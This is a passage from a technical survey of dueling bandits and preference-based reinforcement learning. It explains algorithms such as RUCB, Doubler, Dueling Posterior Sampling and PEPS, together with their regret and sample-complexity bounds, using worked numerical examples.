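The factor γ⁷ weakens the guarantee, and it is 17 for γ = 1.5. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) reports γ = 4.85 in a problem with 16 ranking functions, which makes the factor about 63,000. The learner must also be given γ in advance, and it may drop the best option if the value it is given is too small.

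### Optimistic estimates

Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2014), in a later version under the same title, proved a bound of order K log T that needs neither transitivity condition and no order among the options below the best. It requires only a Condorcet winner. Their method, RUCB, keeps an optimistic estimate for every pair:

uᵢⱼ = (share of duels that i has won against j) + √(α ln t / number of duels between i and j),

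where t is the current round and α > 1/2 is a setting. Each round has four steps.

1. List the potential champions, which are the options whose optimistic estimates are at least 1/2 against every opponent.
2. Pick one of them as champion. If one option was once the only potential champion and has stayed on the list since, pick it with probability at least 1/2.
3. Pick as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate *against* the champion. The champion counts as having an estimate of 1/2 against itself, so it plays itself only if no other option could plausibly beat it.
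4. Hold the duel and update the estimates.

Suppose α = 0.51 and each pair among A, B and C has met 200 times, with results that match the true probabilities. The bonus is then 0.128. C's optimistic estimate against A is 0.269 + 0.128 = 0.397, so C is no longer a potential champion. B's is 0.378 + 0.128 = 0.506, just above 1/2, so B might still be better than A. Whichever of A and B becomes champion, the other is the challenger, so they meet in the next duel. After about 20 more of these duels, B's optimistic estimate falls below 1/2 and A starts playing itself.

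The bonus grows slowly with t, so the algorithm occasionally tests B again. By round t, it needs to have compared A and B about 34 ln t times, which is 313 times by round 10,000 and only 470 by round one million. This is why regret grows like log T.

A problem with K options has about K²/2 pairs, each with an unknown probability. The regret bound in the 2013 version added up over all of these pairs, so it grew like K² log T. The new rule in step 2 avoids this growth. Once the best option has been the only potential champion, it is champion about half of the time whenever more testing is necessary, so most of the remaining regret comes from the K − 1 pairs that include it.

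Writing Δⱼ for the best option's gap over option j and Δₘₐₓ for the largest such gap, the theorem says that with high probability, at every time T,

regret ≤ constant + Σⱼ 2α(Δⱼ + 4Δₘₐₓ)/Δⱼ² × ln T.

This matches the lower bound when all gaps are equal, but when they differ, the largest gap can make the sum much larger than Σⱼ 1/Δⱼ. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) gives a sharper lower bound for problems with a Condorcet winner and an algorithm that matches it.

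The size of the theorem's constant also matters. Zoghi and colleagues ran their experiments with α = 0.51, which makes the constant greater than 10¹⁹⁸ for the three options above and a failure probability of 0.1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in practice. With α = 1 the constant is about 2,250, roughly the regret from playing C against itself for nearly 10,000 rounds. RUCB did far better in the experiments than these constants suggest. On problems with 16, 32 and 64 ranking functions, it ended with less than half the regret of SAVAGE, the best earlier method.

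A learner that only has to name the Condorcet winner may not need to compare it closely with every rival, since an option that loses to even one other option cannot be the winner. Suppose an option loses to the Condorcet winner with probability 0.51 but to a third option with probability 0.9. Establishing the first loss takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 duels, while establishing the second takes only about 1/0.4², or six. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives bounds that use the gaps between all pairs of options in this way. The bounds include a term for the duels needed to find a strong opponent, which falls as the number of strong opponents rises.

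### Turning duels into ordinary bandits

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) assumes latent utilities between 0 and 1 and a linear link with slope 1/2, and uses existing bandit algorithms to choose the options.

Their first method, Doubler, has a left player and a right player. During each phase, the left player draws at random from a fixed list of options, while an ordinary bandit algorithm chooses for the right player and receives a reward of 1 when its option wins. If μ(y) is the expected utility of option y and μ′ is the average utility of the left player's draws, then y wins with probability (1 + μ(y) − μ′)/2. Since μ′ is constant within a phase, the right player faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the best option is still the one with the highest expected utility. At the end of the phase, the left player's list is replaced with everything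 the right player chose during that phase, and the next phase is twice as long.

Doubler works even with infinitely many options, but it adds a factor of log T to the regret when the underlying bandit algorithm's regret is logarithmic. Du, Wang and Huang remove this factor in *Dueling Bandits* with a variant built on algorithms for identifying the best option. For a finite set of options, Ailon and colleagues avoid it with MultiSBM, which runs a separate bandit algorithm for each possible left option and uses each round's right option as the next round's left option. As the best option appears more often on the left, its algorithm runs more often and selects better right options.

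| Method | Assumptions | Must know T? | Regret, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved Filter | Strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Yes | (K/ε) log T |
| Beat the Mean | Relaxed transitivity with known γ, triangle inequality | Yes | (γ⁷K/ε) log T |
| RUCB | Condorcet winner | No | Σⱼ (Δⱼ + Δₘₐₓ)/Δⱼ² × log T |
| MultiSBM | Utilities and a linear link | No | Σⱼ (1/Δⱼ) log T |

In the last row, Δⱼ is a difference in utility, and the bound omits terms that become negligible as T grows.

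The simplest method, Sparring, has two bandit algorithms play each other while both adapt. It had the lowest regret in all 16 scenarios that Ailon and colleagues tested, including some with nonlinear link functions, but they could only conjecture a regret bound. The usual proofs do not apply because each algorithm faces an opponent that keeps changing, and the two might keep each other stuck on poor choices.

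Self-Sparring, from *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017), replaces the two algorithms with one that plays against itself. It keeps a probability distribution over each option's chance of winning. To fill each place in the duel, it draws a number from every distribution and picks the option with the highest draw, a technique called Thompson sampling. It then updates the distributions with the result of the duel.

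The proof assumes approximate linearity, which roughly means that the better of two options also does better against any common opponent. It first shows that the method never stops trying any option, and then that its choices concentrate on the best one. If the opponents' distribution stayed fixed, choosing the other option would be an ordinary bandit problem. But the distribution settles only gradually, so the proof describes behavior in the limit and not after a finite number of duels, such as 1,000.

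### If no option beats all the others

Without utilities, a Condorcet winner is not guaranteed to exist. Zoghi and colleagues examined subsets drawn from 64 ranking functions and found that, for every subset size, more than 97% of subsets had a Condorcet winner, while a complete order from best to worst became rare as the subsets grew. But *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015) reports that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in search data, and that methods which assume one can perform very badly on these problems.

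One alternative is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of winning against the others. At least one always exists. The learner can find one by treating "play i against a random opponent" as an ordinary bandit option that gives a reward of 1 for a win.

The Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.51, and B beats C with probability 0.9. A is the Condorcet winner, but B is the Borda winner because its average win probability is (0.49 + 0.9)/2 = 0.695, compared with 0.51 for A. Zoghi and colleagues prefer A because users would choose it over B in a direct comparison. Strong transitivity rules out this conflict, since the best option then does at least as well as any other against every opponent.

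A Copeland winner is an option that beats the largest number of others. If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the Copeland winner. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* gives two algorithms that work whether or not a Condorcet winner exists. The one for large K has expected regret of order K log K log T, where regret measures how many fewer rivals the chosen options beat than a Copeland winner does.

Copeland winners always exist but are often tied, as in the cycle of dice policies A, B and C from the last section. They can also depend on options that nobody would choose. If a fourth option loses to A and B but beats C, then A and B have two wins each and C has only one, so C is no longer a Copeland winner, even though the preferences among A, B and C haven't changed. Another possibility is the von Neumann winner, which may be a random mixture of options. *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling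 Bandits* (Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues, 2016) studies algorithms that approach it.

### Many options with shared structure

The logarithmic bounds become infinite as ε approaches zero, but a small gap also means a small loss per round. If all gaps equal ε, regret after T rounds cannot exceed εT. The smaller of εT and (K/ε) log T is largest when ε = √(K log T / T), where both equal √(KT log T). Bounds that hold for all gaps therefore usually grow like √T.

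They also grow with K, which is a problem when the options are, for example, all possible answers to a user's question. Contextual dueling bandits handle this by describing each option with d known features. A new set of options arrives in each round, and the learner must use what it learned from earlier ones. In the linear version, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights in every round. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) proves a regret bound for this version that does not depend on the number of options and is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors and the effect of delayed feedback.

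That bound also contains a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the link over the possible differences in utility. With a logistic link and differences of up to 10, the factor is about 22,000. This seems far too pessimistic for a learner that soon plays only good options, because their utilities are similar and the link is steep for small differences.

*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) proves this observation and allows nonlinear utilities. It replaces d with the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of comparisons can keep producing surprises that earlier answers did not rule out. The proof separates rounds in which the learner's estimates are off by at most some amount u from rounds with larger errors. In the first group, regret grows like √T and depends only on the slope for differences up to 4u. The smallest slope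 affects the regret from the second group, but the number of rounds in that group grows much more slowly.

If u = 0.25 and differences can reach 10, the factor from the slope in the √T term is 2.3 instead of 22,000. But the smallest slope still appears in the other term, which is at least 56 million even if its remaining factors equal 1. Regret in this setting is at most 20 per round, so the bound is informative only after about 2.8 million rounds. The theorem therefore gives a better guarantee for long runs. Shorter runs may still perform well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

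Learning is slower with less structure. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) assumes only that similar options perform similarly. Its regret grows like T^((d+1)/(d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. Here d, the zooming dimension, measures how quickly the set of near-best options grows as the standard for "near-best" relaxes. After a million rounds, √T is 1,000, but this rate gives 10,000 for d = 1 and about 32,000 for d = 2.

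### Why policies are not just options

One could try to solve an MDP by treating each policy as an option in a dueling bandit. This is feasible in the workshop, which has 64 deterministic Markov policies. But an environment with 20 states, four actions and 10 steps has 4²⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) such policies, so a bound proportional to the number of options, K, is useless there.

Random trajectories cause a second difficulty. Bradley-Terry guarantees both transitivity conditions when each option has a fixed utility, but a policy's total reward varies from run to run. The dice policies, for example, have no Condorcet winner, so the guarantees for Interleaved Filter and RUCB do not apply. Even when a Condorcet winner exists, another policy may have a higher value. The theorems of Ailon and colleagues allow random utilities, but only with a linear link.

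With such a link, the linear contextual model nearly solves the problem. A policy's value is the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, weighted by the unknown rewards and summed. In the workshop, "run when good, service when worn" is expected to run a good machine 2.25 times and service a worn one 0.75 times. Four such numbers describe any policy, so d = 4 could replace K = 64. But the linear methods assume that the learner knows each option's features. Here the features are these expected counts, which depend on transition probabilities that the learner can discover only by running policies and observing the transitions.

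## How is the best policy found in a small, fully observed environment?

When an environment has few states, a learner can keep a separate estimate for each state-action pair. Novoseller and colleagues use preferences to estimate a reward for each pair and plan with those rewards. Xu and colleagues find the best action in each state without estimating a reward.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS), a method by Novoseller and colleagues, extends Self-Sparring from single options to policies. DPS keeps one probability distribution over the transition probabilities and another over the rewards. Each round has five steps.

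1. Draw a full set of transition probabilities and rewards from the two distributions.
2. Use backward induction to find the best policy for this imagined environment.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 to get a second policy.
4. Run each policy for one episode and ask the judge which trajectory was better.
5. Update both distributions.

Early on, the two draws often differ widely, so the policies take different actions. As the distributions narrow, both policies converge to the best one.

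The agent sees every transition, so it can learn the transition probabilities by counting. For each state-action pair, DPS keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which starts with a small prior count for every possible next state and adds the observed counts. Suppose there are two possible next states, each with a prior count of 1, and a good machine stayed good six of the ten times the operator ran it. The estimated probability that it stays good is then (6 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 7/12.

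### Dividing the credit

Rewards are harder to learn because the judge gives one bit for a whole pair of trajectories. DPS describes each trajectory by its visit counts, the number of times each state-action pair occurs in it. For example, the trajectory "good, run, worn, service, good, run" has two runs of a good machine and one service of a worn machine. The trajectory it is compared with, "good, run, worn, run, worn, run", has one run of a good machine and two runs of a worn machine.

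Let x be the list of differences between the two trajectories' visit counts and r the unknown list of rewards. The difference in total reward is r·x, which multiplies each reward by the matching difference and adds up the results. Let y be 1/2 if the first trajectory wins and −1/2 if it loses. With a linear link of slope c, the average of y is c(r·x), so the comparisons form an ordinary linear regression problem. Novoseller and colleagues absorb c into the rewards and estimate them by ridge regression:

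r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ yᵢxᵢ, where M = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ ≥ 1 keeps the estimates near zero until there are enough data to move them. The table shows what happens in the workshop with λ = 1. The first comparison is the one above. In the second, the judge prefers a lucky trajectory with three runs of a good machine to the trajectory that won the first comparison.

| | Good, run | Good, service | Worn, run | Worn, service |
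|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in first comparison | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Estimated rewards after it | 0.071 | 0 | −0.143 | 0.071 |
| Difference in second comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Estimated rewards after both | 0.238 | 0 | −0.143 | −0.095 |

After the first answer, running a good machine and servicing a worn one get equal credit, because the preferred trajectory included each one more time than the other did. The second answer separates them, but only because the two trajectories happened to differ in these state-action pairs. Credit assignment therefore depends on seeing enough different combinations of pairs.

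DPS then draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹, where β is a factor that grows very slowly with the number of rounds. Neither comparison involved servicing a good machine, so the uncertainty about that reward has not shrunk. Some draws will assign a high reward to servicing a good machine, and DPS will try it.

### Why only differences are informative

Both trajectories have the same length, so the entries of x always add up to zero, and a constant added to every reward cancels out. Novoseller and colleagues call this constant an irrelevant dimension of the rewards. Others arise if the environment forces every policy to visit some state equally often on average. Once the learner knows the transitions well, errors in these dimensions don't affect its choice of policy, because they change the value of every policy by the same amount. In the workshop, the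 added constant is the only irrelevant dimension, so the learner has to find three numbers instead of four.

Regret bounds are harder to prove when learning from comparisons, because the learner incurs regret on both trajectories but learns about rewards only from the difference between them. Suppose one operator services a good machine and then runs it twice, while another runs it twice and then services it. If the machine stays good throughout, the visit counts are identical, so x is zero and the preference between the two trajectories gives no information about the rewards. The usual proofs for linear bandits assume that each choice that adds to regret also contributes fully to learning. Novoseller and colleagues found that these proofs did not apply, so they used a different argument.

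### The assumptions and the regret rate

The environment must be a finite MDP whose state the agent sees. Novoseller and colleagues add four numbered assumptions:

- The latent reward is additive.
- Preferences follow a link function, which must be linear for the theorem.
- The errors in the judge's answers average to zero and rarely take extreme values (the technical term is sub-Gaussian). One-bit answers with a linear link satisfy this automatically.
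- The learner knows an upper bound on the length of the reward vector r.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the Bayesian dueling regret after N rounds eventually grows at the rate

S√(2ANH log A),

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The 2013 method that DPS builds on, by Osband and colleagues, sees a numerical reward after every step. Its bound is of order HS√(AT log(SAT)) after T steps, which looks worse by a factor of H. It would be strange if a learner did better by seeing less.

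The apparent advantage comes partly from the units. Novoseller and colleagues absorb c into the rewards, so their formula measures regret in rewards multiplied by c. With step rewards between 0 and 1, c is at most 1/(2H), so converting back multiplies the rate by at least 2H, which removes the advantage. In the workshop, with c = 1/6, the rate is about 35√N in the original units. If it already applied after 10,000 rounds, the regret would be about 0.35 per round, compared with 4.5 for playing the worst policy twice.

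### How the proof works

The first part of the proof shows that DPS is consistent, meaning that the probability of playing a best policy tends to 1. Suppose DPS stopped trying some action in a state that it kept visiting. It would get no more information about the reward for that action, so the distribution of that reward would stay wide. Eventually, DPS would draw a reward high enough to make it try the action again. It therefore tries every reachable state-action pair infinitely often, and its estimated transition probabilities converge to the true ones. This convergence depends on the Markov property, because DPS pools all visits to a pair regardless of what came before them.

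For the rewards, Novoseller and colleagues use a known theorem on linear regression. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rewards always lie within an ellipsoid around the estimate. The theorem requires that y equals r·x plus a zero-mean error, and the latent reward enters the proof through this equation.

The proof then shows that the ellipsoid shrinks in every relevant direction. If it stayed wide in one direction, two draws would sometimes be far apart in that direction, and the resulting policies would produce trajectories that also differ there. The judge's answers would then reduce the uncertainty. Since there are finitely many deterministic Markov policies, the best value exceeds the next best by some positive gap. Once the estimated values are accurate to within half this gap, DPS picks a best policy.

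The second part bounds the regret of one of the two policies against a fixed opponent. It uses the information ratio,

Γ = (expected regret in the round)² / (information gained in the round about which policy is best).

If Γ has an upper limit, a round can have high expected regret only if it also provides a lot of information. The learner's initial uncertainty about which policy is best limits the total information available. That uncertainty is at most the logarithm of the number of deterministic Markov policies, which is SH log A. The regret of this policy over N rounds is therefore at most √(Γ × SH log A × N), with Γ at its upper limit.

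The Markov property matters again here because it ensures, by backward induction, that one of these policies is best. The workshop has 64 of them, and log 64 is about 4.2. If the best policy could depend on the whole history, the log of the number of policies would be about 29 and would grow exponentially with H.

The latent reward limits Γ to SA/2. A policy's average result against the opponent is a weighted sum of the same SA unknown rewards, so what the learner finds out about one policy also gives it information about others. If preferences between policies were unrelated, the learner might have to test each policy separately.

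In DPS, the opponent is learning too. Consistency implies that the opponent's policy converges, so the same limit on Γ eventually holds. Adding the regret of both policies then gives the rate above. If the learner knew the transition probabilities in advance, the bound against a fixed opponent would hold after any number of rounds.

The argument requires DPS to choose each policy with exactly the probability, given the data, that the policy is best. This may not hold exactly, because DPS draws rewards from a normal distribution, widened by β, that only approximates the exact posterior for one-bit answers.

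### How long before the rate applies?

Xu and colleagues object that DPS could take time exponential in H to converge, and Abdelkareem and colleagues repeat the objection. Neither paper proves that DPS is this slow, but the consistency proof suggests how it could be.

Novoseller and colleagues' proof that DPS returns to a neglected pair relies on a draw in which that pair's reward is at least H/ρ times every other reward. Here ρ is the expected number of visits per episode under a policy that seeks out the pair. Suppose H = 10 and the agent can reach the pair only at the last step, after nine transitions that each have probability 1/2. Then ρ = 1/512, and the required ratio is 5,120. Once some other pair has a clearly positive estimated reward, such a draw is extremely rare. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so DPS may return much sooner. However, the proof gives no useful upper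 bound on how long this takes.

### Experiments with DPS

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS in three simulated environments and ran each algorithm 100 times:

- RiverSwim has six states and two actions. One action leads towards a large reward, but the learner can easily find a small reward by always choosing the other.
- The random MDPs have ten states and five actions.
- In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers divided its positions and speeds into 100 states and gave it at most 500 steps.

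DPS was compared with two other methods. Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC) also learns from preferences but explores by sometimes taking random actions. The method by Osband and colleagues uses the true rewards, so it gives a rough ceiling on performance. DPS did significantly better than EPMC in all three environments and was competitive with the reward-based method.

Most of these tests did not meet the theorem's assumptions. The judge usually followed a logistic link, and Mountain Car episodes vary in length. The version of DPS that often did best also replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes, which are more flexible but have no full regret proof.

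In RiverSwim, most versions learned better from a moderately noisy judge than from an almost error-free one. Novoseller and colleagues explain that it is harder for the learner to escape the small reward when preferences are nearly noiseless.

### One state at a time

Xu and colleagues avoid dividing credit within a trajectory. Their first method, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), needs a simulator that can start from any state. PPS works backwards from the last step and does the following for each state.

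1. Start a dueling bandit routine whose options are the available actions.
2. When the routine requests a duel between two actions, simulate each from this state. After the first action, both runs follow the policy already found for later steps.
3. Ask the judge to compare the two runs, and pass the answer to the routine.
4. When the routine finishes, make its winner the policy's action in this state.

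Since both runs start in the same state and follow the same policy afterwards, any average difference between them comes from the first action.

In the workshop with a linear link of slope 1/6, PPS begins at step 3, where running a good machine beats servicing it with probability 0.667. At step 2, servicing a worn machine beats running it with the same probability, because the operator then has a good machine to run at step 3. At step 1, running beats servicing with probability 0.625. The bandit routine must stop even when two actions tie, as they do for a worn machine at step 3, so Xu and colleagues use routines that only have to find a nearly best option.

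### How errors add up

To keep the final error at most ε, PPS uses the routine to find an action that no other action beats with probability above 1/2 + C₀ε/H. C₀ is the constant from Assumption 1, which guarantees that if one action has a higher value than another, it wins their comparison with probability at least 1/2 plus C₀ times the difference in value. The chosen action's value is therefore at most ε/H below that of the best available action. This step of the proof uses the latent reward, because value is defined in terms of that reward.

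It remains to show that the loss over the whole episode is at most H times ε/H. Let π* be a best policy and π̂ the policy that PPS found. For each step h, compare the policy that follows π* through step h and π̂ afterwards with the policy that follows π* only through step h − 1 and π̂ afterwards. These two policies differ only at step h. Summing the differences in their values over all H steps gives exactly V(π*) − V(π̂), because the values of the intermediate policies cancel. This identity is the performance difference lemma.

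For example, suppose π̂ is "always run" and π* is "run when good, service when worn".

| Step | Expected gain from following π* for one more step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, because both policies run a good machine |
| 2 | 0.5, because the machine is worn half the time and a service then earns 1 more at step 3 |
| 3 | 0, because nothing done to a worn machine earns a reward at the last step |

The total is 0.5, which matches the difference between the two values, 2.25 and 1.75.

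PPS tests each action by starting the simulator in a state, but the lemma uses the loss when π* reaches that state during an episode. These losses are equal because of the Markov property, which means that what happens next does not depend on how the agent reached the state.

### How many comparisons?

Falahatgar and colleagues' routine OPT-Maximize needs on the order of A log(1/δ)/ε₁² duels to find an option within ε₁ of the best. PPS runs it in S states with ε₁ proportional to ε/H. The total is therefore of order

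(H²SA/ε²) log(S/δ) comparisons,

with H times as many simulated steps. In this formula, S counts a state separately for each step at which it can occur. The workshop has five such states, because the machine is always good at step 1. The bound also assumes that the value of the best policy is at most 1, so an error of 0.1 can be a tenth of that value or more.

With 20 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10 and an error of 0.1, the leading term is 10² × 20 × 4 / 0.1² = 800,000 comparisons. At ten seconds per answer, one person would need more than 2,200 hours. The full bound also includes a logarithm, which multiplies the count by about 6 if the failure probability is 0.05, and a factor of 1/C₀², where C₀ is a constant. That factor is about 19 if Bradley-Terry applies to the policies' values. Together they raise the count to about 90 million, before other constants.

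Xu and colleagues use earlier work on visible rewards to derive a lower bound of order SA/ε², or 8,000 comparisons in this example. They describe their method as close to optimal, but the leading term of its upper bound is larger by a factor of H², which is 100 here. Their upper bound on comparisons matches the best upper bound they knew of on episodes for learning from visible rewards, so their analysis gives no sign that preferences require more episodes than rewards when a simulator is available.

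### Exploring without a simulator

Outside a simulator, the agent has to reach a state before it can try an action there. For each state, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) creates an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 for everything else. It gives this reward to EULER, an existing algorithm for learning from visible rewards. For example, to reach the worn state at step 3, the agent learns to run the machine at both earlier steps, which leaves the machine worn 75% of the time.

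When the agent reaches the state, it takes one of the two actions that the bandit routine has selected for comparison, then follows the policy already found for later steps. The next time it reaches that state, it tries the other action. The judge compares the two runs from that state onwards. PEPS is thus a version of PPS in which exploration replaces the simulator.

The proof leaves out any state that no policy reaches with probability above ε/(2S). There are at most S such states, and a wrong action in one of them lowers the return by at most 1, so together they lower the expected return by at most ε/2. In the example with 20 states, the limit is 0.0025, so PEPS does not have to wait for visits to a state that the agent can reach only once in 512 episodes. For each of the other states, the proof uses EULER's regret bound to show that the agent arrives at least half as often as it would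 under the best policy for reaching that state. This step also relies on the Markov property, because EULER's bound holds for MDPs.

The guarantee has two versions. In the first, the routine works to the same preset accuracy in every state. In the second, it has no preset accuracy and uses every visit for comparisons, so its choices are most accurate in the states that are easiest to reach. If μ is the highest probability with which any policy can reach a state, the proof allows an error of ε/(2√(μSH)) there. In the example, this is 0.0035 for a state the agent can always reach and 0.035 for one it can reach 1% of the time. Less accuracy is enough in rarely visited states because mistakes there affect fewer episodes.

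The table gives the bounds for the same example, without constants or logarithms.

| | Comparisons | Steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator | H²SA/ε² = 800,000 | H³SA/ε² = 8 million |
| PEPS, preset accuracy | H²SA/ε² = 800,000 | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε = 1.6 billion + 6.4 billion |
| PEPS, no preset accuracy | HS²A/ε² = 1.6 million | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε = 16 million + 6.4 billion |
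| Lower bound | SA/ε² = 8,000 | HSA/ε² = 80,000 |

Xu and colleagues compare the two versions by their first terms, where the second version reduces the number of steps by a factor of H/ε, here 100, while doubling the number of comparisons. But the exploration term, which comes from learning how to reach the states, is the same for both versions and much larger in this example. With that term included, the second version needs only a fifth fewer steps. The second version's first term would dominate only for errors below 1/(S²H), or 0.00025. The exploration term also includes a cubed logarithm, which makes this worse.

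### What PPS and PEPS require

PEPS needs a judge who can compare parts of trajectories. Each run begins with a stretch in which the agent is only trying to reach the chosen state, and the judge has to ignore that stretch. This is possible when the reward is additive, but a person who watched the whole episode might still find it hard to disregard a bad start.

The guarantees also depend on the bandit routine. OPT-Maximize needs strong stochastic transitivity among the actions in each state, and Beat the Mean, which Xu and colleagues use when there is no preset accuracy, also needs the triangle inequality. Assumption 1 implies neither condition. Abdelkareem and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation, along with the gap to the lower bound. The versions with a preset accuracy also require the learner to know C₀ or a lower bound on it, which a person choosing a judge would rarely know.

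The theorems cover only the policy at the end of training. They do not bound the regret during training, which can be large while PEPS explores states that a good policy would avoid.

### Experiments with PEPS

Xu and colleagues compared PEPS with DPS and EPMC in two environments. The first was a four-by-four grid where the agent moves right or down from one corner to the opposite corner. Three randomly placed squares were worth 1/3 each. The second was a random MDP with 20 states, four at each of five steps. They gave each method between two and eight episodes per non-terminal state, evaluated the resulting policy and repeated each test 32 times.

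In the random MDP, PEPS beat both baselines by more than two standard deviations, and EPMC hardly improved with more data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the baselines explored almost randomly because they could not estimate long-run rewards well enough. In a separate test, PEPS's error grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, as the second version of the guarantee predicts.

The comparison favours PEPS in some ways. DPS is designed to limit regret during learning, but these tests measured only the final policy. Xu and colleagues also tuned several settings for PEPS but used the defaults for the other methods.

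The tested version of PEPS also differed from the one in the theorems. It replaced EULER with Q-learning, which is simpler and faster, and compared actions in whatever state the agent reached. On the grid, it had at most 120 episodes, enough for 60 comparisons, whereas the leading term of the bound with preset accuracy is about 115,000 comparisons for an error of 0.1. Its good results with so few comparisons show that the bound can be far too pessimistic for a small environment.

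## What has been proved for large environments?

Suppose the workshop operator reads ten gauges, each showing a whole number from 1 to 100, instead of seeing whether the machine is good or worn. The environment now has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ states. The operator will never see most of them, so they can't estimate each state separately, and a bound that grows with the number of states is useless.

Function approximation avoids this problem by assuming realizability, which means that the unknown functions belong to a known class. If the reward for each action is a weighted sum of the ten readings, the learner only has to find ten weights per action, and what it learns in one state applies to all the others. The transition probabilities need a class too. The results below assume that realizability holds at least approximately.

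### How large is a class of functions?

Most useful classes contain infinitely many functions, so theorists count them only up to a small error. The covering number of a class is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them at every input. One example is the class of functions wx, where the input x and the unknown weight w both lie between 0 and 1. Every function in this class is within 0.05 of one of the ten functions with weights 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With ten such inputs that add up to at most 1, each with its own weight, 10¹⁰ functions are enough for the same error. Bounds usually contain the logarithm of the covering number, which is at most about 23 in the ten-weight example.

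A small covering number means that a learner with the right data can identify the function, but finding that data may take a long time. Suppose one of a million trajectories has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. There are a million candidate functions, one for each trajectory, and the natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, yet the learner may have to try almost every trajectory.

The eluder dimension, which appeared earlier in a bound for dueling bandits, measures this second difficulty. Formally, an input is a surprise at accuracy ε if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier inputs (their squared differences add up to at most ε²) but differ by at least ε on the new one. The eluder dimension at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is a surprise at the same accuracy, which can be ε or coarser. In the example with a million trajectories,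 it is 999,999. Up to logarithmic factors, it is d for weighted sums of d features and the number of state-action pairs for a table.

### Turning preferences into rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning already has algorithms for large classes. Wang and colleagues therefore use one of these algorithms for exploration and planning, and build an interface that supplies it with rewards.

1. Run a random policy once and keep its trajectory, τ₀, as a fixed comparator.
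2. Let the ordinary learner produce a trajectory τ and request its reward.
3. Look at all the reward functions that fit the answers so far. If they agree closely on r(τ) − r(τ₀), return that difference without asking the judge.
4. Otherwise, have the judge compare τ with τ₀ many times. Convert the share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the link, return it, and discard the reward functions that no longer fit.

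Suppose τ wins 70% of its comparisons with τ₀ under the Bradley-Terry model. Solving 1/(1 + exp(−x)) = 0.7 gives x = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, which the learner uses as the reward of τ. This value is the reward of τ minus the reward of τ₀, but subtracting the same constant from every trajectory's reward does not change which policy is best.

Wang and colleagues' proof that an unknown link can leave the best policy undetermined uses an example with three outcomes. The first beats the second with probability 0.7, the second beats the third with probability 0.8, and the first beats the third with probability 0.903. Under Bradley-Terry, the two steps are worth 0.847 and 1.386. Another link, straight up to a difference of 0.3 and flatter after that, fits the same answers with steps of 0.2 and 0.3. Now offer the agent a choice between the second outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the first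 with probability 0.61 and the third otherwise. The gamble loses 0.024 on average under Bradley-Terry and gains 0.005 under the other link. (Their paper prints the two probabilities of the gamble the other way round, and then the certain outcome is better under both links. The example works once they are swapped.)

### What the reduction costs

The link must be known, and its slope must stay above a positive minimum, α. The ordinary learner must also tolerate small errors in its rewards, which is a mild condition because any tabular learner tolerates errors of order ε/H. Whether the environment must be Markov and what form the reward must take both depend on the learner. A learner that needs a reward at every step requires an additive reward and a judge who compares single state-action pairs, while a learner that accepts one reward per episode can work with comparisons of whole trajectories.

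The judge has to answer questions only when a trajectory is a surprise, so this happens at most d times, where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class (with an unknown constant added to each function). If the learner tolerates errors up to g, each surprise takes on the order of d/(α²g²) comparisons. The total is of order

d²/(α²g²) comparisons,

up to logarithms, and the number of episodes is the same as for learning from visible rewards.

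Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards. This is a fair summary of the number of episodes needed, but it understates the number of human comparisons. In an environment with 20 states, four actions, ten steps per episode, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the total reward is at most 10. For a permitted error of 1 in that total, their bound for tabular environments has leading terms of 80,000 episodes and about 17 million comparisons, or roughly 200 comparisons per episode. The bound on comparisons is much lower when the reward is simpler than the environment. If the reward depends on only ten features, the bound falls to about 260,000 comparisons.

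Step 4 also assumes that the judge answers the same question repeatedly and independently, but a person would remember the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about rankings. In the standard model, one ranking of K trajectories contains K/2 independent comparisons, but they think a person is unlikely to rank copies of the same item independently. Several judges could share the repeated questions, provided they all have the same latent reward.

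They also give a version, P-OMLE, that builds the comparisons into the learner and asks about each trajectory once. For whole-trajectory rewards, this reduces the dependence on d from d³ to d, but the number of comparisons also grows with the complexity of the transitions.

### Labels instead of comparisons

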